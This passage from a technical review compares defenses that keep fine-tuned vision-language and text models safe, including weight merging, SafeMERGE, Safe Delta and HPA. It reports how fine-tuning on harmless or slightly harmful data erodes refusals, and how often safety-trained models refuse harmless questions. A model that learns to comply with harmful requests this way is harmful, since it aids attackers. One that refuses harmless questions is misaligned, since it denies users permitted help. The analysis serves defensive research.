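They compared this linear merge with DARE and TIES. TIES discards small weight changes, and when the models change a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If safety training raised a weight by 0.3 and chat training lowered it by 0.1, an equal average raises it by 0.1, while TIES raises it by 0.3.

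The researchers also merged Tulu-2-VL with the safety-trained model and, separately, with the model from the first merge. Tulu-2-VL is a VLM built with the same recipe from Tulu 2, a text model with Llama 2's architecture but different instruction training.

| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM before safety training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 64.3% |
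| Safety-trained model | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 42% |
| Safety-trained + Chatty, linear | 0.3% | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| Safety-trained + Chatty, TIES | 0.4% | 1.8% | 60.7% |
| Safety-trained + Chatty, DARE | 0.9% | 1.4% | 61.1% |
| Safety-trained + Tulu-2-VL, linear | 1.2% | 1.8% | 61.6% |
| First linear merge + Tulu-2-VL | 1.1% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

Linear merging beat TIES and DARE by only about a point on each measure, too little to rank the three with confidence. The result does suggest that the extra steps in TIES and DARE are unnecessary here. Repeated merging gave the best visual accuracy and the highest overall score. If the second merge used the same 4:6 ratio, the safety-trained model supplied only 16 percent of the final weights (0.4 × 0.4), yet about 99 percent of the attacks still failed.

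The safety-trained model's low average visual accuracy came almost entirely from its 2 percent on MME, where it had probably refused or answered in the wrong form. If merging had raised that score to 60 percent and left the other two tests unchanged, the average would have been about 61.5 percent. The merge may therefore have recovered accuracy more by getting the model to answer again than by restoring any ability to interpret images, though the effect would be the same for a customer.

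Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna as the backbone and this time also reported refusals of harmless XSTest questions. The third row of the table below is a calculation of what the merged model would have scored if behavior changed in proportion to the weights, assuming the same 4:6 ratio.

| Vicuna-based VLM | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless questions refused | Visual accuracy |
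|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| Chatty | 57.6% | 93.1% | 24.7% | 61.9% |
| Weighted average of the two scores | 35.0% | 56.3% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Actual merged model | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

The merged model was as safe as the safety-trained one, although the safety-trained model supplied less than half of the weights. It also refused far fewer harmless questions than it would have if refusals changed in proportion to that model's share of the weights. Heavily diluting the safety training seems to preserve refusals of plainly harmful requests but not refusals of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.

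Visual accuracy, however, fell below the weighted average. The merged Vicuna model scored 49.4 percent, almost 12 points lower than the Vicuna-based VLM without safety training. The loss for Llama 2 was under 3 points. Lee and colleagues call the Vicuna result balanced, but few customers would accept such a loss, and mixing VLGuard into the training data had left the Vicuna-based VLM's visual accuracy at 60.9 percent.

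In a fine-tuning service, the customer's model would replace Chatty in the merge. The provider could train one safety model for each base VLM and reuse it for every customer. But WildVision-Chat covers many kinds of conversation, and a model trained only to name dog breeds may merge less well with the safety model. Lee and colleagues warn that merging may work poorly when the two models had different training regimes. Choosing a ratio for each customer would also take time. On the four GPUs they used, the safety tests took about a minute per model and the visual tests about 90 minutes, so testing nine ratios would take over 13 hours. Using a short test on the customer's own task instead would be much faster.

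### SafeMERGE changes only some layers

A single λ weakens the customer's training in every layer, including those where that training did no harm. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), a method for text models, merges only selected layers. It chooses them with Safe LoRA's similarity test, using the approximate matrix C. A layer whose similarity is at least τ keeps its whole update.

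Where Safe LoRA would replace a failing layer's update with CΔW, SafeMERGE mixes it with an update from a safety model, which the provider has trained once with LoRA on at most 2,500 safety examples:

merged update = α × customer's update + (1 − α) × safety model's update

With τ = 0.65 and α = 0.7, which worked well for Qwen2 7B, a layer with a similarity of 0.80 stays as it is. In a layer with a similarity of 0.50, a weight that the customer's training raised by 0.10 and the safety training lowered by 0.02 would rise by 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.064.

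SafeMERGE uses C only to select layers and never applies it to the final weights, so it does not shrink updates the way Safe LoRA does. But like Safe LoRA's test, its test ignores the sign of an update, so it cannot recognize updates opposed to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe τ as catching those too.

The table gives results after LoRA training on math problems. The harmfulness columns show the share of answers that Llama-Guard 3 flagged as unsafe on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests. "Whole-model merge" is a version of Farn and colleagues' method.

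| Treatment | Math accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Math accuracy, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Whole-model merge | 77.1% | 13.5% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

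Merging the whole Qwen model erased half of its math improvement from fine-tuning and removed only about half of the added harm. SafeMERGE kept the math improvement and made both models safer than they were before fine-tuning. The extra safety must come from the safety model, because returning to the original weights could only have restored the original level of safety. SafeMERGE therefore works partly by adding safety training. Its main results do not include a test for over-refusal.

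The choice of layers mattered. When the researchers selected layers by how far the weights had moved instead of by similarity, Llama 3.1's math accuracy dropped to 42.1 percent and 17.4 percent of its answers were still harmful. This suggests that the size of a weight change is a poor indicator of whether it is unsafe. The researchers found no clear advantage to DARE or TIES over linear merging. TIES did well for Llama 2 on math but failed on biomedical questions and on the other three models.

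A version for VLMs would need everything that Safe LoRA would, plus a safety model trained on harmful requests with images.

### Safe Delta selects individual changes

*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works on individual weight changes, again in text models. It estimates how much each change damages safety, then keeps the set most useful for the task while the total damage stays under a limit.

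Suppose three changes raise the task score by 6, 5 and 2 points and lower the safety score by 4, 1 and 1 points, and the limit on lost safety is 2. The provider rejects the first change and keeps the other two, which together raise the task score by 7 points. A provider with many customers can use the same limit for all of them, while the number of rejected changes varies with the data.

The remaining changes still do some damage to safety, so Safe Delta adds a compensation vector, a further weight adjustment meant to offset it. For example, suppose an output equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and harmful requests typically give the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. If fine-tuning on the task raises w₁ by 0.2, the output for these requests rises by 0.2, and lowering w₂ by 0.1 can cancel that. For a dog photograph with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the output still rises by the full 0.4. Compensation works less well the more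 the task's inputs resemble those of harmful requests.

IRR (Identify, Remove, and Recalibrate; Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) similarly deletes the weight changes it classes as unsafe and then recalibrates the ones it keeps.

### Harmonious Parameter Adaptation resets columns in a VLM

Wang, Che and colleagues designed Harmonious Parameter Adaptation (HPA) for a safety-aligned VLM that learns one visual task after another. After standard training on each task, the provider adds the LoRA update to the model, compares the new weights with those from before the task, and resets a small share of the columns in every linear layer. Each column contains all the weights that multiply one of the layer's inputs.

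To decide which columns to reset, the provider needs two calibration sets. For safety, HPA uses 8 harmful images with harmful instructions, answered by the aligned model itself, so the original alignment data are not necessary. For the task, it uses 128 samples of the customer's data. The provider runs each set through the model, records the inputs X to every layer, and computes H = 2XᵀX. Each weight then gets two scores:

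safety score = (old − new)² / [H_safety⁻¹]ⱼⱼ
task score = (old − new)² / [H_task⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

The numerator is the squared change in the weight. Dividing by [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ multiplies this by a measure of how active input j is on the calibration examples, after discounting whatever the other inputs could make up for. If the inputs were unrelated, this measure would be twice the sum of input j's squared values. A weight gets a high safety score if training changed it a lot and its input is highly active on harmful requests. HPA averages the scores over each column.

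Eight examples can supply more than 4,600 input vectors per layer, because each image contributes 576 vectors in LLaVA-1.5. They cover few kinds of harm, though. The images are drawn from VLGuard's four categories, and two of the study's three safety tests also come from VLGuard, so the calibration set matches the tests fairly well.

Both scores contain the same squared change, so whether a column counts as more important for safety or for the task depends only on which examples make its input more active. The scores also don't measure whether a change weakened or strengthened refusals, so HPA may reset changes that were harmless or even useful for safety.

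Next, HPA marks the top k percent of columns by safety score and the top k percent by task score. Many columns appear in both groups. The provider wants to reset p percent of all columns, where p is half of k, and proceeds in this order:

1. Reset the columns that are important only for safety.
2. If these make up less than p percent, add columns that are important for both, starting with the highest balancing score, φ = safety score − α × task score.

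The coefficient α varies by layer between 0.4 and 0.8. It is near 0.4 in layers where safety scores are generally higher than task scores, and near 0.8 in layers where they are generally lower. When α is higher, the task has more influence, and a shared column is less likely to lose what it learned from the customer's data.

The share p falls evenly from 15 percent in the first layer to 5 percent in the last. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, that is about 614 columns in the first layer and 205 in the last. Wang and colleagues chose this schedule because layers near the output tend to hold more task-specific knowledge. The schedule may not be the best one for safety, since VLGuard training had its largest effect on the later layers of Lee and colleagues' VLM.

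### A four-column example

Take a matrix with one row and four columns. To make the steps visible with so few, let the provider mark the top three columns in each ranking and reset two. (HPA's real shares are much smaller.)

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New weight | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Squared change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Input activity, safety examples | 9 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
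| Input activity, task examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety score | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Task score | 1 | 8 | 3 | 12 |

Columns 1, 2 and 3 have the highest safety scores, and columns 2, 3 and 4 have the highest task scores. Column 1 matters only for safety, so the provider resets it to 2. Column 4 matters only for the task, so the provider leaves it as trained.

One reset remains, for either column 2 or column 3. With α = 0.6, the balancing scores are 8 − 0.6 × 8 = 3.2 for column 2 and 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 for column 3. Column 2 has the higher safety score, but resetting it would reduce task performance more, so the provider resets column 3 to 1. The weights are now (2, 3, 1, 4).

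### The orthogonal step

HPA also adjusts the columns that keep their new weights. It treats the old matrix as one long vector and removes from the update the part that points along it:

adjusted update = ΔW − (⟨ΔW, W_old⟩ / ‖W_old‖²) W_old

⟨ΔW, W_old⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. In the example, the old weights are (2, 1, 1, 2) and the full update is (−1, 2, 1, 2). The sum of products is −2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 5, and the squared length of the old weights is 10, so HPA subtracts half of the old weights from the update, which gives (−2, 1.5, 0.5, 1). Columns 2 and 4 use their adjusted values, 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and 2 + 1 = 3, while columns 1 and 3 return to their old values. The final weights are (2, 2.5, 1, 3).

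This step is meant to protect what the model learned in earlier tasks. It restricts the update much less than the projections in SaLoRA or GuardSpace do, because it removes only one direction per layer, out of almost 17 million for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. The removed direction corresponds to scaling all the old weights up or down together. The final update does not satisfy even this restriction exactly. In the example, the final update is (0, 1.5, 0, 1), and the sum of its products with the old weights is 3.5 instead of zero, because resetting columns 1 and 3 removed parts of the update that had balanced the rest.

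### Which parts of HPA matter?

Wang and colleagues tested the steps separately after training on all six tasks, with harmful examples making up 0.1 percent of the data. The task score is an average over the six tasks, but it is not a true percentage because one task uses a caption score that can exceed 100. The last column shows the average drop in scores on earlier tasks since the model learned them.

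| Steps used | Average attack success | Average task score | Drop on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 66.7 | 24.3 |
| Reset columns with the highest safety scores | 6.0% | 73.5 | 5.8 |
| Reset only columns important for both | 11.5% | 74.2 | 5.2 |
| Safety columns first, then balancing score | 9.7% | 74.8 | 7.0 |
| Full method, with orthogonal step | 7.2% | 76.6 | 3.9 |

The plain reset gave the lowest attack success, 6.02 percent compared with 7.22 percent for the full method, but the full method scored 3.1 points higher on the tasks. Wang and colleagues say that the balancing score improves task performance while maintaining safety, but attack success rose from 6.0 to 9.7 percent when they added it.

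The plain reset also raised task scores. The old weights encoded the earlier tasks as well as the refusals, so restoring some of those weights protected both. A customer who fine-tunes on only one task has no earlier tasks to protect, so a reset would probably lower accuracy somewhat.

The effect of the orthogonal step is harder to explain. Removing one direction in 17 million should barely change a model, unless training had strongly scaled the old weights. Yet the step raised the average task score by 1.8 points and lowered attack success by 2.5 points. Chance variation between runs may explain part of this. A modest change to the calibration set, from 8 safety examples to 16, had effects of similar size, lowering the full method's attack success to 5.9 percent and its task score to 74.9. Using 64 or 128 examples brought no further gain.

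The share of columns, p, matters more. With the same p in every layer, raising p steadily improved safety but lowered task scores. The researchers concluded that p had to be at least 10 percent for the model to stay safe across the six tasks.

HPA was slightly ahead of Safe Delta on both safety and task performance when the data were harmless, and further ahead on safety when the data were harmful. For a provider with a single customer job, the plain reset is probably the part of HPA to try first, because it needs no α or orthogonal step and the "old" weights are those of the aligned VLM. If the same customer returns for a second job, HPA would reset to the weights left by the first, including any safety loss that the first reset missed. The provider could avoid this by keeping the original aligned weights and using them for the columns that matter most for safety, but the model would then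 lose some of what it learned from the first job.

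## What do the defenses cost on visual tasks?

A defense that reverses part of a weight update can also reverse part of what the customer wanted the model to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this most directly on VLMs, comparing HPA with other methods as a safety-aligned model learned six visual tasks in sequence. HPA kept the model almost as safe as it was at the start. It also gave the model the highest average task score, mainly by reducing forgetting of earlier tasks. But on tasks it had just learned, the model scored lower than without a defense, which is the loss a customer with a single task would notice.

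Two text-only studies from 2026 found that comparisons between defenses can change when researchers select models for task accuracy or test many methods under the same protocol.

### Six tasks in a row

Wang and colleagues built their safety-aligned model from an early version of LLaVA-1.5 7B, so that it would not already have seen the task data. It then learned six tasks in this order:

1. Questions about driving scenes (DriveLM)
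2. Naming the object in a photograph (ImageNet)
3. Describing a photograph (Flickr30k)
4. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about stocks (StockQA)
5. Science questions (ScienceQA)
6. Questions about text in a picture (TextVQA)

ScienceQA had 12,726 training examples, and the other tasks had 10,000 each.

*Average performance* is the mean of the six task scores after the last round of training. *Backward transfer* measures how much the model forgot:

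backward transfer = average over tasks 1 to 5 of (final score − score right after learning the task)

For example, suppose a model scores 90 on its first task and then learns another. If it ends with 60 on the first task and 80 on the new one, its average performance is 70 and its backward transfer is −30.

*Average attack success* is the mean attack success rate on three safety tests: 558 harmful requests about harmless images and 442 harmful images, both from VLGuard, and 487 examples from Ch3EF, another multimodal safety benchmark. The table gives results for harmless training data.

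| Method | Average performance | Backward transfer | TextVQA accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model before the tasks | 11.78 | – | 0.02% | 2.86% |
| No defense | 65.68 | −25.62 | 56.60% | 42.56% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65.85 | −24.90 | 56.53% | 42.35% |
| Replay | 69.25 | −21.40 | 59.85% | 31.07% |
| SEFE | 66.49 | −20.83 | 54.19% | 42.46% |
| Model Tailor | 68.79 | −10.29 | 52.84% | 28.29% |
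| SPPFT | 61.06 | −29.81 | 53.70% | 46.35% |
| Safe Delta | 73.32 | −6.91 | 53.67% | 5.02% |
| HPA | 75.73 | −4.87 | 52.36% | 4.75% |

Without a defense, fine-tuning on harmless data made a VLM that had already learned to refuse harmful requests with images more likely to comply with them. The attack success rate rose from 0.18 to 76.88 percent on harmful requests about harmless images, and from 2.04 to 25.34 percent on requests with harmful images.

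Only Safe Delta and HPA kept average attack success near its original level. Their safety results differ by about four answers out of 1,487, which is too few to rank one above the other.

Elastic weight consolidation gave almost the same results as no defense, so its penalty probably barely restricted training. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they calculated each weight's importance from safety examples or from earlier tasks. They assume that the provider cannot reuse the alignment data, so their replay method probably stored examples from the earlier visual tasks and does not test adding safety examples. SEFE and Model Tailor were designed to reduce task forgetting, and neither preserved safety well.

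The result for SPPFT, which freezes the safety layers, is more informative because this model had learned to refuse requests with images, unlike the backbones on which Lee and colleagues had tested the method. Freezing still failed to protect those refusals on VLGuard, where attack success on harmful images was 47.96 percent, almost twice the rate without a defense. SPPFT did help on Ch3EF, where attack success was 13.14 percent, compared with 25.46 percent without a defense. Refusals learned from images may depend on layers that SPPFT left trainable.

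### Less forgetting, but weaker learning

The reported scores are enough to calculate how well each method learned the first five tasks before any forgetting. With HPA, the model's final average on those tasks was 80.4, down 4.9 points since learning them, so it must have averaged 85.3 right after training. The table gives the same calculation for other methods.

| Method | First five tasks, right after learning | First five tasks, at the end | Points forgotten |
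|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.1 | 67.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay | 92.5 | 71.1 | 21.4 |
| SPPFT | 92.3 | 62.5 | 29.8 |
| Model Tailor | 82.3 | 72.0 | 10.3 |
| Safe Delta | 84.2 | 77.3 | 6.9 |
| HPA | 85.3 | 80.4 | 4.9 |

HPA reduced forgetting by almost 21 points but scored nearly 8 points lower right after learning, so it finished about 13 points ahead.

The individual tasks show the same pattern. HPA finished about 15 points ahead of fine-tuning without a defense on each of the first two tasks, driving and ImageNet. It finished 2.5 points behind on stocks, 2.1 behind on ScienceQA and 4.2 behind on TextVQA, which the model had learned most recently.

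Without a defense, the model lost almost all of its gain on driving questions. It scored 18.95 before any task training and 19.32 at the end, while a model trained directly on driving scored 49.63. With HPA, the model kept about half of that gain, with a final score of 35.01.

Some of what models forget in such experiments is how to format their answers. *SMoLoRA* (2024), an earlier benchmark with the same first author, trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on a similar sequence of tasks without safety alignment. About 98 percent of answers had the requested format when each task had its own LoRA weights, but only 78 percent did when all tasks shared one set. Choosing LoRA weights according to the instruction restored the format and raised average performance from 46.2 to 72.0. A model can therefore lose many points by answering one task in the style of another, even if it still interprets the image correctly.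 This matters much less to customers who use a model for only one task.

### A caption score inflates the average

Wang and colleagues label all their task scores as percentages, but some of their Flickr30k scores exceed 150. They don't name their measure, but the scores fit CIDEr, a common measure of how closely a caption matches human descriptions, which can exceed 100. *SMoLoRA* uses Flickr30k as a captioning task and reports scores of up to 176.

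This affects the comparison because caption scores also vary more between methods than most of the accuracies do. HPA scored 144.80 on Flickr30k, compared with 106.64 without a defense. That one difference accounts for more than 6 of HPA's 10 points of advantage in average performance. Leaving out captions changes the averages as follows:

| Method | Average, all six tasks | Average without captions |
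|---|---|---|
| No defense | 65.7 | 57.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Replay | 69.3 | 54.7 |
| Model Tailor | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| SPPFT | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Safe Delta | 73.3 | 59.6 |
| HPA | 75.7 | 61.9 |

HPA and Safe Delta still rank highest, but HPA's advantage over the undefended model falls to 4.4 points. Replay and Model Tailor drop from above the undefended model to below it. The estimate that HPA scored nearly 8 points lower right after learning also includes the caption score, so it is not a difference of nearly 8 percentage points in accuracy.

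### Do the results depend on the order of the tasks?

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other task orders. One started with ScienceQA and ended with stocks, and the other started with ImageNet and ended with ScienceQA.

| Order and method | Average performance | Backward transfer | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA first, no defense | 85.17 | −11.76 | 62.49% |
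| ScienceQA first, Model Tailor | 78.00 | −3.23 | 49.72% |
| ScienceQA first, HPA | 79.45 | 3.64 | 7.39% |
| ImageNet first, no defense | 74.94 | −13.90 | 61.90% |
| ImageNet first, Model Tailor | 71.00 | −8.82 | 37.00% |
| ImageNet first, HPA | 77.21 | −4.72 | 5.52% |

HPA kept attack success below 8 percent in both training orders, but its task performance relative to no defense varied with the order. It was only 2.3 points ahead with ImageNet first and 5.7 points behind with ScienceQA first. The paper nevertheless claims that HPA did better on all metrics.

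However, the score of 85.17 may be an error. If the undefended model scored about 87 on stocks, as in the other experiments, the reported forgetting implies that it averaged about 97 on the first five tasks right after learning them. Directly fine-tuned models averaged only 87 on those tasks. If the score is right, HPA's weaker learning outweighed its reduction in forgetting in this task order.

The attack success rates without a defense are also much higher than the 42.56 percent in the main experiment. The different order may explain this, but Wang and colleagues do not say whether these runs used only harmless data.

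Task performance also depends on how much of the model HPA resets. The loss in performance remained limited when HPA reset between 5 and 15 percent of the columns in every layer. Safety required resetting at least 10 percent, so a provider would have a fairly narrow range of 10 to 15 percent. Resetting more columns in early layers than in late ones balanced safety and task performance better than resetting the same share in every layer.

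### What can a customer with one task expect?

TextVQA gives the closest estimate of how much the defenses reduce accuracy on visual tasks, because it was the last task in training and no later task could make the model forget it. HPA reduced TextVQA accuracy by 4.2 points and Safe Delta by 2.9. Elastic weight consolidation had almost no effect on accuracy or safety.

Customers might see a different loss, because most start with a VLM that can already answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues' model scored only 0.02 percent on TextVQA before training on the tasks. It had not gone through visual instruction tuning and probably rarely answered in the expected form. HPA lost 4.2 points on TextVQA, or 7.5 percent of the improvement. Suppose fine-tuning raises a customer's model from 70 to 80 percent accuracy. Losing 7.5 percent of that improvement would lower accuracy by less than one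 point, but losing 4.2 points would erase almost half of the improvement. The experiment doesn't show which estimate is more realistic.

The safety benefit might also differ, because the 42.56 percent attack success rate came after six rounds of training on almost 63,000 examples, and one round on a customer's data may weaken safety less. The main results include task scores for models fine-tuned directly on one dataset, but not their attack success rates.

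HPA's calibration sets are small enough for most customer jobs, but Wang and colleagues report no running times.

### Comparing safety at similar task accuracy

A defense can make a model look safer by preventing it from learning much. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should therefore choose training settings by task accuracy, as practitioners do, and then compare safety.

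The experiments used four text-only models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on five harmless datasets with four LoRA settings, for 80 runs in total, and evaluated after each of five epochs. The safety test had 1,840 harmful questions from existing benchmarks. All the fine-tuning ran on a single A100 GPU.

The researchers compared ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA, which projects the updates of selected layers after training. For ordinary LoRA, they chose the version with the highest task accuracy. For Safe LoRA, they reported both the most accurate version and the one with the fewest harmful answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on math problems and science questions.

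| Version | Math accuracy | Harmful answers after math training | Science accuracy | Harmful answers after science training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 5.1% | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% | 69.9% | 6.7% |

On math, the safest version lost most of what the model learned. The most accurate version kept nearly all of the improvement and gave harmful answers only slightly more often than the safest one. A provider willing to lose at most one point of accuracy would choose the most accurate version, which gave less than half as many harmful answers as ordinary LoRA.

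On science, ordinary LoRA was both more accurate and safer than the most accurate version of Safe LoRA. With Qwen3 8B, Safe LoRA similarly improved accuracy and safety on math but worsened both on science.

Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two epochs of fine-tuning and then less common, while task accuracy kept improving. For both 8-billion-parameter models, the final harmful-answer rates were close to those before fine-tuning. A researcher who stopped after one epoch could therefore credit a defense with solving a problem that further training would have reduced anyway. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered.

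Wang and colleagues' visual experiment did not compare methods at equal task accuracy. A fairer test would stop undefended training when the model reached HPA's TextVQA accuracy of 52.4 percent, then compare attack success. The safety gap would probably still be large, because the two methods were so far apart, but it might be smaller than the main results suggest.

### Short answers can look unsafe

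Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a measurement problem that could affect visual tasks. Models fine-tuned on the ARC dataset learned to answer with a single letter, and those fine-tuned on BoolQ learned to answer "True" or "False". Some models then gave the same kind of answer to harmful requests. When asked how to destroy evidence of a murder, for example, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard 3 labeled the answer unsafe.

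Flagging meaningless answers as unsafe can greatly exaggerate the benefit of a defense. When Qwen3 4B was trained on ARC with ordinary LoRA, Llama Guard flagged 48.7 percent of its answers, compared with 4.5 percent for the safest version of Safe LoRA. Many of the flagged answers were probably meaningless letters, so Safe LoRA may have helped mostly by restoring normal sentences.

Most of the six visual tasks, including the last three, also call for short answers. Wang and colleagues count any response that isn't safe as a successful attack, which may be too strict. In one of their examples, they asked the model what weaknesses someone could exploit in the daily routine of a person in a picture. After training on driving questions, the undefended model replied that the person's quickest escape route was to run out of the house. The model didn't refuse, but its answer would hardly help an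 attacker.

Some of the 42.56 percent may therefore be irrelevant answers. Reading a sample would show how many. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend reporting perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, because incoherent answers usually have high perplexity. Another option is to rewrite harmful requests in the format of the customer's task.

The choice of judge and test questions can also change conclusions. Judging responses by compliance generally identified more failures than judging them by harmful content. After math training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of questions and less safe on another.

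### SafeTune's audit of published methods

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) built SafeTune, a software library that runs many published defenses under the same protocol, because comparable tests were lacking. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA for one epoch on up to five kinds of harmless text data, then averaged the refusal rates on seven sets of harmful text requests.

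The refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 cases, but by widely varying amounts. Training on code reduced it by 64.5 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B and by only 0.3 in Qwen3 4B. Training on math data reduced it by at most 5.6 points in any model. A provider therefore can't predict how much the refusal rate will fall from the type of data alone.

The table compares three methods that act at different times. Task Arithmetic takes the weight difference between a more strongly aligned model and the original, and adds it to the customer's model. SafeGrad changes the training, while NPO makes the model unlearn harmful answers afterwards. The numbers are average refusal rates on harmful requests.

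| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task Arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Many of these rates are higher than the original model's, so the methods added refusals instead of only preserving them. The comparison does not show how often the models refused harmless requests.

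Seven other training-time defenses, including SPPFT and AsFT, hardly improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not work consistently across model families. This agrees with SPPFT's poor result on visual tasks but contradicts the favorable results AsFT's developers reported. Seth and colleagues ran each test only once, and they kept the training settings fixed, so better settings might have helped some methods.

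Their evidence on task performance is harder to interpret. In a medical test, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. SafeMERGE raised the rate to 72.0 percent in 4.3 seconds, and the resulting model scored 53.1 percent on a medical exam. But the exam did not measure what the model had learned from the conversations, since the original model scored 52.5 percent and the fine-tuned one 50.6. A method that undid all of the fine-tuning would have scored almost as well as SafeMERGE.

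In the same test, a badly chosen strength could ruin a model. Task Arithmetic at full strength lowered the refusal rate to 13.5 percent and the exam score to 20.7 percent. At a fifth of that strength, the refusal rate was 72.0 percent and the exam score was 50.0 percent.

A test on loan decisions measured the customer's task more directly. Training on 1,035 decisions raised a model's decision-quality score from 0.341 to 0.524, and repairing its weights afterwards raised the score to 0.616. The repair also restored refusals of generally harmful requests, which rose from 87.5 to 93.5 percent. However, it left most of the damage that mattered to a lender. On the fair-lending test, the model still justified decisions with protected attributes such as sex or religion in 91.7 percent of answers, compared with 66.7 percent before fine-tuning.

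## Do the defenses hold when customers supply harmful image-text data?

Most defenses do not hold when customers supply harmful image-text data. When Wang and colleagues repeated their six-task experiment with about ten harmful examples in every 10,000, attack success rose for every method they tested. Only HPA, which resets some weights after training, kept the rate below 10 percent. The experiment covers only this low fraction of harmful data, and the evidence at higher fractions comes from text-only models and from a VLM trained without any defense. A provider can also screen the data before training, which helps against some kinds of harmful data but misses others.

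### Why harmful examples are harder to resist

When the data is harmless, fine-tuning weakens safety as a side effect. A model learning dog breeds could reach the same training loss with its refusals intact, so a defense can search for weights that achieve both. But a harmful example pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer, so the training loss on it can fall only if the model becomes more likely to comply, which is the behavior the defense is meant to prevent.

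Each harmful example also has a strong effect on training. The usual training loss for one word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the desired word, and the gradient on that word's score has size 1 − p. If the model already names the right breed with a probability of 0.8, a dog photograph produces a gradient of size 0.2. If an aligned model would begin a compliant answer with a probability of only 0.001, the harmful example produces a gradient of size 0.999, about five times as large. As training continues, the gradients from the dog photographs shrink because the model gets them right, while those from the harmful examples stay large until the model complies.

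The defense therefore has to stop the model from learning the customer's harmful examples while it learns the rest, usually without any information about which ones are harmful.

### Ten examples in ten thousand

At a harmful fraction of 0.1 percent, a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 10 harmful ones. If the provider trained in batches of 128, roughly one batch in eight would contain a harmful example. Wang and colleagues' benchmark has six datasets, five with 10,000 training examples each and ScienceQA with 12,726, so the model saw about 63 harmful examples over the whole sequence of datasets.

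The table compares average attack success after training on harmless data and after training with the harmful examples. The last three columns give the harmful-data result for each of the three tests.

| Method | Average, harmless data | Average, 0.1% harmful | Harmful requests, harmless images | Harmful images | Ch3EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 42.56% | 58.22% | 81.54% | 45.70% | 47.43% |
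| Elastic weight consolidation | 42.35% | 59.45% | 83.15% | 47.96% | 47.23% |
| Replay | 31.07% | 55.46% | 77.24% | 42.31% | 46.82% |
| SEFE | 42.46% | 46.80% | 82.62% | 27.60% | 30.18% |
| Model Tailor | 28.29% | 40.52% | 67.20% | 15.16% | 39.19% |
| SPPFT | 46.35% | 63.95% | 93.91% | 80.09% | 17.86% |
| Safe Delta | 5.02% | 24.26% | 50.90% | 5.66% | 16.22% |
| HPA | 4.75% | 7.22% | 1.43% | 5.66% | 14.58% |

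Replay reduced attack success by 11 points when the fine-tuning data was harmless, but by less than 3 points when it was harmful. It probably stored only earlier visual tasks, in which case nothing in the training data counteracted the harmful examples. SPPFT, which freezes the safety layers, again left the model less safe than no defense did. Training may have fitted the harmful examples by changing the other layers.

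Safe Delta and HPA were almost equally safe after fine-tuning on harmless data, but differed by 17 points after fine-tuning with harmful examples. Nearly all of that gap comes from the test that pairs harmful requests with harmless images, where successful attacks rose from 7 to 284 out of 558 for Safe Delta and from 4 to 8 for HPA. The two methods scored the same on harmful images and differed by only eight answers out of 487 on Ch3EF.

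HPA's increase came mostly from Ch3EF, where successful attacks rose from 45 to 71. The aligned model had allowed 31 before any task training. Ch3EF is the only test not drawn from VLGuard, and HPA's calibration set follows VLGuard's categories, so HPA may protect refusals less well for kinds of harm outside those categories.

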